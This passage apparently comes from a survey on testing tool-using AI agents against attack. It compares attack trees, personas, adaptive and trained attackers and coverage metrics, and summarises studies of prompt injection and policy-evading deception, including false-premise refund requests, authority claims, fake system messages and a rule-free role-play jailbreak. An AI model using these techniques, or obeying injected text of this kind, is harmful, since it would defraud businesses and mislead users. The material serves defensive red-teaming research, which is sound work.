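An attack tree still has to be turned into working tests. In *STAF*, Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues (2025) used language models to write test scripts from attack trees for vehicles. With GPT-4.1, their system wrote 60 scripts, of which 22 were distinct, while GPT-4.1 alone wrote nine. With DeepSeek-V3, the system's scripts scored zero for whether they would run. The researchers scored only three scripts per setting, so these results are mainly a reason to remove duplicates and check that generated tests run.

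### Attacks missing from the tree

The main objection to attack trees is that they contain only the attacks their authors thought of. Schneier acknowledges that an author may forget an attack, and recommends giving the tree to other people to extend, possibly over several months. The refund tree has at least two gaps. Its goal is a single refund of up to $100, so it leaves out a thief who takes $240 in three payments of $80. It also has no leaf for the programming flaw described earlier, which a customer exploits by typing database code instead of an order number.

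Another problem is that a leaf may be marked as tested after only one wording of the attack has been tried. Either the false supervisor's six messages or the invented metadata that GPT-Red used on OpenAI's vending machine would be enough to mark leaf 6 as tested, but passing against one is weak evidence that an agent would pass against the other.

Defenders of trees can reply that a list of personas has the same gaps, but they are harder to see. The refund table shows that nobody has tested the poisoned ticket. A manager can also see that the tree has no branch for repeated payments, which would be harder to notice in twenty scripts. This reply works well for leaves that are listed but untested, but less well for attacks that nobody has imagined, because those don't appear in the table.

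A team can address the wording problem by assigning each leaf to an adaptive attacker separately, with its own attempt budget. The attacker might get 50 attempts at posing as someone with authority, then 50 at getting a false approval past the filter. This would also limit the repetition that He and colleagues found in trained attackers, because a hundred successes on one leaf would not count as tests of the others. Some automated attackers already work through a list of attack types in a similar way. The team should also leave some attempts unassigned and add a leaf whenever the attacker finds something new.

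### Evidence from related experiments

There is very little experimental evidence on whether attack trees find more failures in tool-using agents than personas, adaptive attackers or fuzzing do. The closest studies compare other methods or test other kinds of system.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment, done before AI agents existed, in which practitioners looked for threats using either attack trees or misuse cases. A misuse case, like a persona, describes a hostile user and what that user tries to do. The practitioners tended to identify more threats with attack trees, as students had in two earlier experiments. This supports using trees to plan tests, but the participants were only listing threats, and a longer list does not necessarily help testers find more failures.

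A fixed structure can also help an automated attacker. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that guided attacks on ten practice computers, with 103 subtasks in total. The models either chose each next step from a fixed map of 30 known techniques or planned their own steps. The map raised the share of subtasks completed from 13.5% to 71.8% with Llama 3 8B, but only from 75.7% to 78.6% with GPT-4, a difference of three subtasks, though GPT-4 needed about three times as many queries without the map. These models date from before 2025, and current ones may need even less help with planning. The map linked techniques in sequence and had no AND or OR nodes.

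*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest comparison on agents. Its program maps an agent's code, including known weaknesses and guardrails, and finds paths from places where an attacker can enter text to dangerous operations. A language model then writes a conversation of up to five turns to test each path. AgentLens found 11 confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents, and eight in the coding agent Aider. The fuzzer AgentFuzz found three in Langflow and none in Aider.

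Some of that advantage may come from AgentLens's longer conversations, since AgentFuzz is limited to single prompts. When Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on Aider with one part removed at a time, it found fewer vulnerabilities without the paths and fewer without the multi-turn conversations, so both contributed.

AgentLens's map comes mostly from code and leaves out much of what a human author would add, so it is not an attack tree. For the refund agent, such a map might show a single path from the chat window to the refund tool. The attack tree has four attacks along that path, each based on a different lie or form of pressure.

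## What coverage means and how much each method reaches

Coverage is the share of a listed set that a test has exercised, so a coverage figure means little until the tester names the set. Suppose a map lists only the path from the chat window to the refund tool, and an attack tree places four attacks along that path. A single test of the path would cover the whole map but only one of the four attacks. People who favour personas, adaptive attackers, fuzzing and attack trees tend to measure coverage against different sets.

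### Six things to count

Suppose the shop expands its set to ten personas, all of whom type in the chat window. Seven want a refund that policy forbids. The other three want one each of the following: another customer's address, a customer list sent to an outsider, and a series of small refunds that total more than the cap. In each row of the table, coverage is the share of listed items that the personas try. Apart from the list of techniques, the numbers are invented.

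| What the tester counts | The list | What the ten personas try | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker goals | 5 forbidden outcomes | 4 | 80% |
| Policy clauses | 6 clauses of the refund policy | 3 | 50% |
| Entry points | Chat, tickets, order notes, photographs | 1 | 25% |
| Tool-call sequences | 16 ordered pairs of the shop's 4 tools | 4 | 25% |
| Techniques | 34 ways of constructing an attack | 6 | 18% |
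| Distinct successful attacks | Unknown | 2 found | Unknown |

The 34 techniques come from a taxonomy used in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). The taxonomy sorts injected text by how the attacker constructs it, for example by claiming authority, imitating a system message or switching languages. It was designed for indirect prompt injection, but many of the techniques would also work in a chat window.

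The shop's manager could truthfully report 80% or 18% coverage, depending on the list used. The figure rises to 86% if the list includes only social engineering, because the personas' six techniques are all among the seven that the taxonomy puts in that class. Coverage of tool sequences depends even more on the choice of list, because real sequences can be any length and the tester has to choose a cutoff.

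A coarse list of threats is easy to cover completely. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a coverage score that counts how many of six threat categories a test activates, so six well-chosen prompts could reach the maximum score. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, use a much finer grid that combines type of harm, attack method and working environment. Their benchmark has 1,600 cases across 124 categories of harm, or about 13 per category, however many combinations of attack method and environment each category allows.

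Testers also disagree about whether an attack must succeed to count toward coverage. With persona suites, they usually count every attack tried. Damianakis and Psounis count a technique only if it succeeds at least once, and He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, apply the same rule to combinations of consequence, method and environment. Under this rule, a stronger guardrail lowers the attacker's coverage, and an agent that resists every attack produces a score of zero however thorough the test was. A team needs the count of attempted attacks to know which attacks an agent was tested against when it passes, and the count of successful ones to decide what to repair.

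### Generic personas against an attacker who has read the policy

The policy is an obvious list to work through when testing a customer-service agent. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test yet of generic personas against an attacker that plans around the policy. The IBM team built that attacker, called CRAFT, and set it against an airline's customer-service agent.

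The researchers started with 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran each task with an agent that ignored the policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked the differences by hand. This left 20 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action.

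CRAFT has four modules, each a language model with its own instructions:

- The PolicyAnalyzer copies out the passages of the policy that bear on the request.
- The DeceptionPlanner picks a false premise that would make the request acceptable, such as insurance the customer never bought.
- The AvoidanceAdvisor lists true facts that the attacker should keep quiet about, such as the type of ticket.
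- The DialogueExecutor talks to the agent for up to 30 turns and returns to the false premise when the agent resists.

Each attacker made four runs at each task, or 80 runs in all.

| Attacker | Runs that succeeded | Tasks broken at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 13 of 20 |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 13 of 20 |
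| Plain user | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |
| Stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 10 of 20 |

For these rates, GPT-4o played every attacker and also ran the agent. All five models that Nakash and colleagues tested date from 2024, so the rates describe older models. The gap between CRAFT and the plain user was also unusually wide with GPT-4o in both roles. Over all 25 pairings of the five models, CRAFT averaged 61.1% and the plain user 46.7%.

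The plain user is a simulated customer who asks for the forbidden thing without any tricks. The stock jailbreak is a well-known text that tells a model to play a character with no rules. The plain user succeeded in 34 runs and the jailbreak in 28, so the jailbreak gave no sign of helping, though the difference could easily be chance. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 40 runs, which is not a clear improvement on asking plainly either. Persona writers should therefore include a plain user and compare every more theatrical character with it. If the angry customer and the fake administrator do no better than the plain user, their tone and titles are adding little.

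CRAFT's 56 successes are harder to attribute to luck. When Nakash and colleagues removed its modules one at a time, the success rate fell to 46.6% without the DeceptionPlanner, 55.0% without the PolicyAnalyzer and 67.5% without the AvoidanceAdvisor. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing a lie that fits a clause of the policy.

A person could also plan an attack by reading the policy. CRAFT makes its plan once per task and reuses it in all four runs, without learning from earlier ones. Nakash and colleagues call the set-up static. CRAFT does adjust its wording during a conversation, but so do the simulated users it was compared with. It is in effect a persona based on the policy and played by a language model. The experiment is good evidence for reading the policy before writing personas, but it provides little evidence about the value of adapting.

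It also assumes that the attacker has the whole policy, whereas a real thief would have to discover the shop's $100 cap.

A second set of 30 retail tasks shows that testing with a plain user alone can be misleading. The agent had to check a secret token before changing anything on an account, and the check always failed. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, the plain user never got past this rule in 120 runs. CRAFT got past it three times, in two tasks.

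### Spreading tests over outcomes and tool sequences

CRAFT starts from a request that someone has already chosen. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier problem of which requests to test. It gives GPT-5 a description of an agent's tools and a broad category of harm, such as leaking private information. GPT-5 first lists six specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, then writes five test cases for each, one at a time, with the previous cases in view. Each new case must lead the agent through a different sequence of tools or change the hostile content the agent will meet. In a second stage, an attacker model rewrites the cases that the agent refuses.

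Zhou and colleagues applied this to 16 agents with four categories of harm each. They compared the result with Agent-SafetyBench, a static benchmark, and with two simpler generators. The first wrote all 30 cases for a category directly, each independently of the rest. The second listed outcomes first, but still wrote each case independently.

| Source of the test cases | Distinct tool sequences per agent and category |
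|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 5.8 |
| One step, cases written independently | 15.6 |
| Two steps, cases written independently | 18.3 |
| SIRAJ | 28.4 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as about twofold for tool sequences and 2.5-fold for outcomes. SIRAJ's lead over the static benchmark comes mostly from its size, since it produced 1,920 cases and the benchmark has 429. When they cut SIRAJ down to 429 cases, it averaged 6.6 sequences against the benchmark's 5.8. That comparison is not very informative either, because 429 cases spread over 64 combinations of agent and category average only 6.7 per combination, so neither set could have scored much higher.

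The other rows are more useful. Showing the generator its earlier cases added ten sequences. Any persona writer could easily use the same method by having a model read the first nine personas and write a tenth that leads the agent through a new sequence. SIRAJ covers more outcomes than the one-step generator only if the tester asks for a longer list than the six per category used in the main experiment, because the one-step generator's 30 cases already contained an average of 6.68. Zhou and colleagues tried lists of up to 15.

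These are also planned sequences, which GPT-5 predicted before any agent ran. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent followed the full planned sequence in 63.5% of the successful attacks they checked on GPT-5 mini. A team that wants to claim coverage of tool sequences should use its logs to count the sequences its agents actually ran.

The cases stayed varied after the trained attacker rewrote them, with about 94% of the sequences still unique. Each attack had to keep the outcome and tools of its original case, so the attacker could not converge on a single kind of attack.

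### Working through a list of techniques

AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis's program, gives an adaptive attacker a list of techniques instead. The list has 132 sub-techniques, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. For each AgentDojo scenario, AutoPI first tries the standard "important message" template. An attacker model then writes one short injection for each sub-technique. If these fail, it rewrites each one up to three times within the same sub-technique, using a judge model's explanation of why it failed. That allows up to 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts, and the search stops at the first success. In another setting, AutoPI skips the list and uses all its attempts to rewrite the template.

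The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, with no added guardrail. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers: the one from *AutoDojo*; PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies it collected beforehand; and Climbing the Hill, a model trained by reinforcement learning. For the success rates below, each attacker was allowed roughly equal computing power, but *AutoDojo*'s used about three times its share. The technique counts come from longer runs.

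| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Techniques in a sample of 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template, one try | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| *AutoDojo*'s attack | 62.2% (without the hardest suite) | 21 | 18.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

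Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI did with the list but used far fewer techniques. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority.

Damianakis and Psounis also measure how much two successful attacks differ. If *A* and *B* are the sets of techniques in the two attacks, the Jaccard distance between them is

*J* = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

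An attack that combines authority with urgency and one that combines authority with fiction use three techniques between them and share one, so their distance is 0.67. The average distance was 0.75 for AutoPI with the list, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for *AutoDojo*'s attack and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill.

The lead of 31 techniques to 22 overstates AutoPI's advantage, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. With 98 successes each, the lead over PIMiner shrinks to two or three techniques. Scoring AutoPI against the taxonomy it works from is also somewhat circular. To limit this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful text three times without knowing which attacker wrote it. They also compared the texts using two similarity measures that don't depend on the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's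 on one measure and more varied on the other.

The count is less reliable when an agent is hard to break, because it includes only techniques used in successful attacks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios with the list, and the template alone broke four. Those six successes used nine techniques, compared with seven for Climbing the Hill. AutoPI had tried far more than nine, so most of the gap between nine and 34 is due to the model's resistance.

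Technique coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If *S* is the set of techniques a team tests, *C* is the full set, and *R*(*c*) is the share of scenarios in which the agent survives technique *c*, then

min over *S* of *R*(*c*) ≥ min over *C* of *R*(*c*)

The tested set can therefore overstate the agent's strength but cannot understate it. Damianakis and Psounis quote an example from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to text disguised as a turn in the conversation, the model survived in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently did not use it enough.

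ASPIRE shows a similar trade-off between success rate and the number of vulnerabilities found. One component looks for new weaknesses and another follows up known ones. Damianakis and Psounis report that the follow-up component alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring component succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The full system used 98.4% of the agents' tools and reached every place where an attacker could leave text. Both sets are small enough to cover completely, so we can infer little from these figures about how many combinations remain.

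### Adaptive attackers that use few strategies

Damianakis and Psounis show that several adaptive attackers use some kinds of attack more often than others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one such attacker, RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B, then trained the model to resist the successful attacks. The attacks clustered on two templates. After this training, injections from a family it had not included succeeded in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%.

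Despite this rise, the average success rate across all five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Two of the five were the templates RL-Hammer had settled on, so the average probably overstates the benefit of the training. Training on a narrow attacker seems to have helped against similar attacks, but it could leave other weaknesses slightly worse.

Their remedy, RETA, includes a reward for unfamiliar strategies, which requires a measure of unfamiliarity. It works as follows:

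1. A language model reads each injection and describes its strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished.
2. The program turns the descriptions into vectors and finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. This set is called a dictionary.
3. For a new injection, the program picks the few basic strategies that come closest to explaining it. A judge model rates the explanation from 1 (poor) to 5 (complete).
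4. The program converts the rating *q* into an explainability score, *E* = (*q* − 1)/4, and pays the attacker a diversity reward of 1 − *E*.
5. Every 50 training steps, successful attacks with *E* below 0.5 enter the archive from which the program builds its next dictionary, so repeating them earns less.

He, Wang and colleagues checked the reward by scoring attacks against a separate, fixed dictionary. Without the reward, average explainability rose from 0.797 to 0.860 over five phases of training, so the attacker became more predictable. With the reward, it fell from 0.777 to 0.659.

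They also trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on an unseen attack called ChatInject. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% to 25%. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The run with the reward therefore ended only five percentage points lower, and much of its improvement came from starting at a higher rate. The result is promising, but one pair of runs on a small model doesn't prove that the reward helps.

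Even so, the measure would suit a persona suite. A team could have a model describe the strategy behind each persona and flag any persona whose strategy can be explained as a combination of the others.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

A team can count the untested items on a list of techniques or entry points, but nobody has a list of all the attacks that would work on an agent. Ecologists don't have a full list of the species in a forest either, so they estimate how many they have missed from how often they see the same species again.

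The simplest method compares two independent searches. If the first finds *n*₁ failures, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the Chapman estimate of the total is

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

If the shop's personas find 12 distinct failures and an adaptive attacker finds 15, with five in common, the estimated total is about 34. Together the two searches have found 22, so about 12 remain. Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects are left after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the formula to links within a mathematical proof.

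AutoPI's results allow a rough check of the formula. AutoPI, which works through the list of techniques, succeeded with 31 of them. The three methods it was compared with together succeeded with 28, and 25 were common to both groups. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 34.7. The taxonomy has 34 techniques, and each worked for at least one method. The estimate is close because AutoPI and the other methods all searched widely.

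The formula fails badly when one search starts from the other. The standard template contains five techniques. When AutoPI spent its attempts rewriting that template, it succeeded with 20 techniques, including those five. The formula then estimates a total of (6 × 21)/6 − 1 = 20, which implies that none remain to be found, although 14 others worked elsewhere. The same error would occur if a team used its personas as seeds for an adaptive attacker and then compared what each method found.

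A second method needs only one series of tests. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, describes the Chao2 estimate. If a team has found *S* distinct failures, of which *Q*₁ appeared in exactly one test and *Q*₂ in exactly two, the estimated total is approximately

*N* = *S* + *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂)

With 14 failures, six of them seen once and three seen twice, the estimated total is 14 + 36/6 = 20. This is a lower bound, and it becomes an unbiased estimate only if the unseen failures are about as easy to find as those seen once.

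A fixed set of personas breaks the assumptions behind both methods. If the shop runs its ten personas 20 times each, almost every failure they can cause will turn up repeatedly. *Q*₁ falls to zero, and the formula gives an estimate of complete coverage, even though the search has covered only the failures those ten personas can cause. Failures that need a poisoned ticket or database code cannot appear, however many times the runs are repeated. Ten new personas from the same author would help less than they seem to, because personas built on the same ideas tend to find the same failures, which inflates the overlap between the two sets.

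The failures also have to stay the same while the team counts them, so the team can't pool results from before and after a change to the system prompt. The team also needs a rule for deciding when two finds are the same, such as whether a refund obtained by posing as a supervisor is the same failure as one obtained by posing as an administrator. If one list is complete but matching errors leave only half the entries on the other matched to it, the simplest version of the two-list formula gives twice the true total.

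Small samples also limit what can be estimated. *SENECA* (2026), a study of small-sample estimators, simulates searches with ten observations each. It identifies conditions under which no estimator of the total number of kinds is consistent, meaning that none would approach the true number as the sample grew. A handful of successful attacks on a robust agent could easily meet those conditions.

A shop could improve its chances by having several people write personas separately, having some of them use tickets instead of the chat window, freezing the system during the test, and agreeing on the matching rule beforehand. It should still treat the result as a minimum.

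No published study seems to have estimated the unseen failures of an agent's guardrails in this way. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the cumulative share of harmful requests that an attacker has got through after each successive strategy. These curves resemble such an estimate, but they measure how quickly failures appear within a set budget of strategies, and they can flatten simply because the strategies have run out. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses repeated sightings to estimate how many of an agent's actions are missing from its logs, but it uses only synthetic data. It cites VSAT, which uses the same approach to estimate how complete a set of security audits is. VSAT's auditors are language models, but they examine web applications rather than agents.

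## Whether extra failures come from adapting, retrying or replaying

Nasr and colleagues' search found far more failures than a single template, but it had up to 800 tries per scenario. Some of the extra failures may have come from retrying rather than adapting, and a team could find such failures by running its personas more times.

### What retrying alone can do

Suppose the false supervisor gets the $90 refund in 5% of conversations. The earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives a 64% chance of at least one refund in *k* = 20 runs. A team that compared one run of the script with 20 tries by an adaptive attacker could find a success rate of 5% for the script and 64% for the attacker, even if adapting didn't help.

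The formula gives too high a figure when scenarios differ in difficulty and the team uses their average success rate. Suppose a script works 60% of the time in five scenarios and never in five others. The average is 30%, so the formula gives 66% after three tries. The true figure is 47%, because repeating the script never breaks the other five scenarios. The team can avoid this error by estimating *p* for each scenario, applying the formula to each, and then averaging the results.

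Tries can also depend on each other. A model running with little randomness gives much the same reply to the same message, so repeats add little. In a single conversation, the agent can see the attacker's earlier attempts, which may make it more suspicious. And an adaptive attacker changes its text between tries, so *p* itself changes. A more general formula covers all these cases:

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ)

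Here *h*ᵢ is the chance that try *i* succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. When an attacker resends the same text, *h* usually falls from one try to the next, because the easy scenarios break first and only the hard ones remain. Useful adaptation slows or reverses this fall.

### One payload sent three times

Dingeto and Leeney tested how much adapting adds to retrying. Many of the attacks in *AgentRedBench* exploit a detail the user left out. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a summary to the account owner without giving an address, and a planted note might supply a false one.

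The test used 96 scenarios, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, the agent and the judge. In one condition, the attacker sent a payload (the planted text) once. In another, it could send the same payload up to three times. In the adaptive condition, it also had three tries but rewrote the payload after each failure, using the judge's comments. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded fully or partly.

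| Aim of the attack | Scenarios | One try | Same payload, three tries | Adaptive, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the attacker's link in the agent's reply | 40 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Change what a message says | 34 | 47.1% | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| Change who receives a message | 22 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| All | 96 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 77.1% |

Repeating the payload broke 13 more scenarios than a single try, and adapting broke another eight. The 95% interval for the 8.3-point gain from adapting runs from −4 to +21 points, so the true effect could be a small loss or a large gain. The test used only one random seed. When Dingeto and Leeney reran the test with explicit cues to act added to the planted text, the gain shrank to about four points, because the cues helped the repeated payload more. They consider the version without cues the fairer test of subtle attacks.

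If all tries had been independent with the same 55.2% chance, three would have broken 91% of the scenarios. Repeating the payload broke only 68.8%, which means that a payload tends to keep working or keep failing in a given scenario. This is partly because some types of attack are harder than others. Doing the calculation separately for each type lowers the prediction to 84%, which accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest must come mainly from differences between scenarios and payloads of the same type. A team that runs each persona three times therefore learns less than it would from three independent tests.

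The adaptive condition also combined two changes, new text and the use of feedback to write it. Dingeto and Leeney did not test three fresh payloads written without feedback, so variety alone may explain some of the eight extra scenarios. In a small pilot, they looked at 15 scenarios that needed a second or third try. The attacker changed its cover story substantially in 60% of these and only reworded the text in 27%. In the other 13%, the agent had never read the payload, so the attacker could learn nothing useful from the failure.

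The way the scenarios were chosen probably also made adapting look less important. Of 1,731 candidates, only those in which an attack on Haiku had worked at least partly during development were kept, and that set was then trimmed to 215. This raises all the success rates and leaves less room for an adaptive attacker to do better. In the main test on eight models, with up to five tries, 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first try. The average number of tries before a success ranged from 1.07 on Gemini 3 Flash to 2.41 on the more resistant GPT-5.4.

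Dingeto and Leeney trained their filter on attacks written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It caught 99.2% of those models' attacks on four business services left out of training, but only 85.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which supplied training data. The filter cut attack success on three agent models from 86–88% to 10–11%. That test sent the same payloads with the filter on and off. It is good evidence that the filter stops those payloads, but an attacker who adapted them to the filter might succeed more often.

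### Fifteen rounds with a memory

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, gave attackers many more chances to learn. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, including one where the attacker tries to persuade a support assistant to include a forbidden referral code in its replies. An attacker model has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier messages, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender starts each round with no memory, as the shop's agent would if a thief opened a new chat after every refusal.

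Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing fought five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945. In the first round, attackers won 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, they had won 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in an ICML abstract. The difference amounts to 13 battles, and 13 battles also ended early on events that did not meet the final definition of success.

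The next table pools the three defenders. Its last column estimates *h*, the chance of winning a given round among battles not yet won.

| Rounds | Battles won | Chance of winning per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 32 | 1.7% |
| 4–5 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6–10 | 37 | 0.8% |
| 11–15 | 23 | 0.5% |

The attackers' chance of winning in a given round rose about fivefold once they had seen a reply, then fell but stayed above its first-round level. If it had stayed at that level throughout, they would have won 4.7% of battles by round 15 instead of 11.4%. But they won only three battles in the first round, which is too few to rule out retrying alone as the explanation. The true first-round rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and independent retries at that rate would win 13% of battles by round 15.

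Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment that gave both versions of the attacker 15 tries per battle but let only one see its earlier messages and the defender's replies. The attacker with memory won 13 of 36 battles, while the one without it failed on all 540 of its tries. This is strong evidence that memory mattered in these scenarios.

The experiment covered only three scenarios, and the benefit depended heavily on the attacker. Opus won 11 of the 13 battles, and GPT-5.4 won the other two. Two of the wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The experiment also does not show what kind of memory helped. An attacker that cannot see its earlier messages may write nearly the same one 15 times, so some of the benefit could come from avoiding repetition rather than reading the replies.

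The defenders in these tests used no real tools. They wrote structured answers, and a program checked the text. In a smart-home scenario, for example, the attacker won if the answer listed unlocking a door as a completed action. The results therefore measure what models decide, and give little evidence about guardrails that act after that decision, such as the shop's refund rule.

### Starting a new chat

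Defenders did better when they remembered earlier rounds. In tests by Jain and colleagues with Opus as the attacker, Opus won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started afresh each round and 17 of 54 against defenders that kept the whole conversation. It won only eight when the instructions were written for a continuing conversation.

Most of the drop from 31 to 17 came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts action items from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 to one. They fell from 13 to 11 in a scenario about leaking a previous user's password and stayed at five in one about accepting a rejected paper. Memory can help an agent resist repeated attempts, but these results do not show that it usually does.

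A thief at the shop can keep arguing in one chat or open a new one after each refusal. The false supervisor's six messages test only the first approach. The shop could easily test the second by sending the six messages in six separate chats, rewritten so that each makes sense alone. It should also record whether it is counting messages or chats, since 15 messages in one chat are a different test from 15 new chats.

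### Pooling several attackers

Using several different attackers can also find more failures. The three attacker models in Jain and colleagues' main test together won 25 battles against Opus, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini, each with a different message. That is 1.7 to 2.2 times as many wins as the best single attacker had, but from three times as many battles. Running the best attacker three times as often would probably have produced more distinct winning messages.

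Counting broken scenarios gives a better idea of what the other attackers added. Compared with the best single attacker, pooling broke no more scenarios against Opus, one more against GPT-5.4, and three more against Gemini. One of these extra scenarios was a game shop, where the attacker poses as the game master to get an item for free. As the attacker, Opus lost all five of its battles against Gemini in this scenario, but it won 10 of 15 in a later experiment. More tries by the same attacker therefore found a failure that had seemed to need a different attacker. Against GPT-5.4, however, Opus still won none of 15 battles, while GPT-5.4 attacking itself had won three of five.

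### Why the two studies disagree

The benefit of adapting was uncertain and fairly small in Dingeto and Leeney's test but large in the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues, probably mainly because the first try worked much more often in Dingeto and Leeney's test. They kept scenarios that attacks had already broken, and a single payload worked in 55% of them. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, and the first message almost never worked. Adapting has less to add when resending a message works half the time than when it works one time in 300.

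The studies also compared adaptive attackers with different baselines. Dingeto and Leeney's attacker without feedback sent the same payload each time, while Jain and colleagues' attacker without memory wrote a new message for each try. An attacker with three tries can use feedback only twice, compared with 14 times for one with 15. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model than Opus 4.6, so it may have made less use of the feedback.

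*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found a case where adapting was worse than starting over. The target was a chat model behind a monitor for cyber misuse, so the attacker wanted harmful text instead of a tool call. An attacker model made 20 runs at each of 100 harmful requests. Each run had ten turns, and the attacker learned whether each earlier try had got past the monitor and the model. The researchers estimated *p* for each request from the first turns and applied the formula to each request separately. For every number of turns above one, repeating the first turn would have worked better than adapting. The first turn worked about 20% of the time. Repeating was still better after an improved attacker prompt raised this to 26%.

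Together, the three experiments suggest that adapting helps most when first attempts rarely work, but they differ in so many other ways that this is only a reasonable guess. If it is right, a team with a weak guardrail can learn a lot by running its personas repeatedly, but will need adaptive attackers more as the guardrail improves.

Feedback and skill can also matter when the number of tries is fixed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacker model share notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers had to plant text that made a model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 tries against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

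| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker upgraded from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker can read the defender's reasoning | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker can save strategies that worked in earlier scenarios | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon attacker can save strategies that worked in earlier scenarios | 65% | 95% |

Retrying cannot explain these differences, because the limit was 150 tries in every case. More tries did help, though. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant defender. When the same model was also the attacker, it broke 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within the full 320. Three weaker Gemini models attacking the same defender broke none within 150. A team that runs an adaptive attack with a weak attacker model may therefore make many tries and still find no failures.

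### Fixed templates and trained attackers

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) compares fixed templates with trained attackers on 141 AgentDojo cases held out of training. Their own attacker, TrajRed, rewrites a hand-written template to suit the user's task and the attacker's goal. They trained it with partial credit for each step an agent took towards that goal. At test time, each injection had one try per case, so extra attempts cannot explain a higher score. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B.

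| Attacker | Attack success rate, averaged over four suites |
|---|---|
| Best of six fixed templates | 21.3% |
| RL-Hammer, trained on final success | 16.6% |
| TrajRed's model before training | 28.0% |
| AdvAgent, trained towards the attacker's tool calls | 34.9% |
| TrajRed, trained on partial progress | 41.8% |

An attacker that had not yet learned anything about the agent gained about seven points over the best fixed template by rewriting the template for each case. Training added about 14 more. A persona's author could get some of those first seven points by fitting the script to the task. But training does not guarantee a better attacker, since RL-Hammer did worse than the best template.

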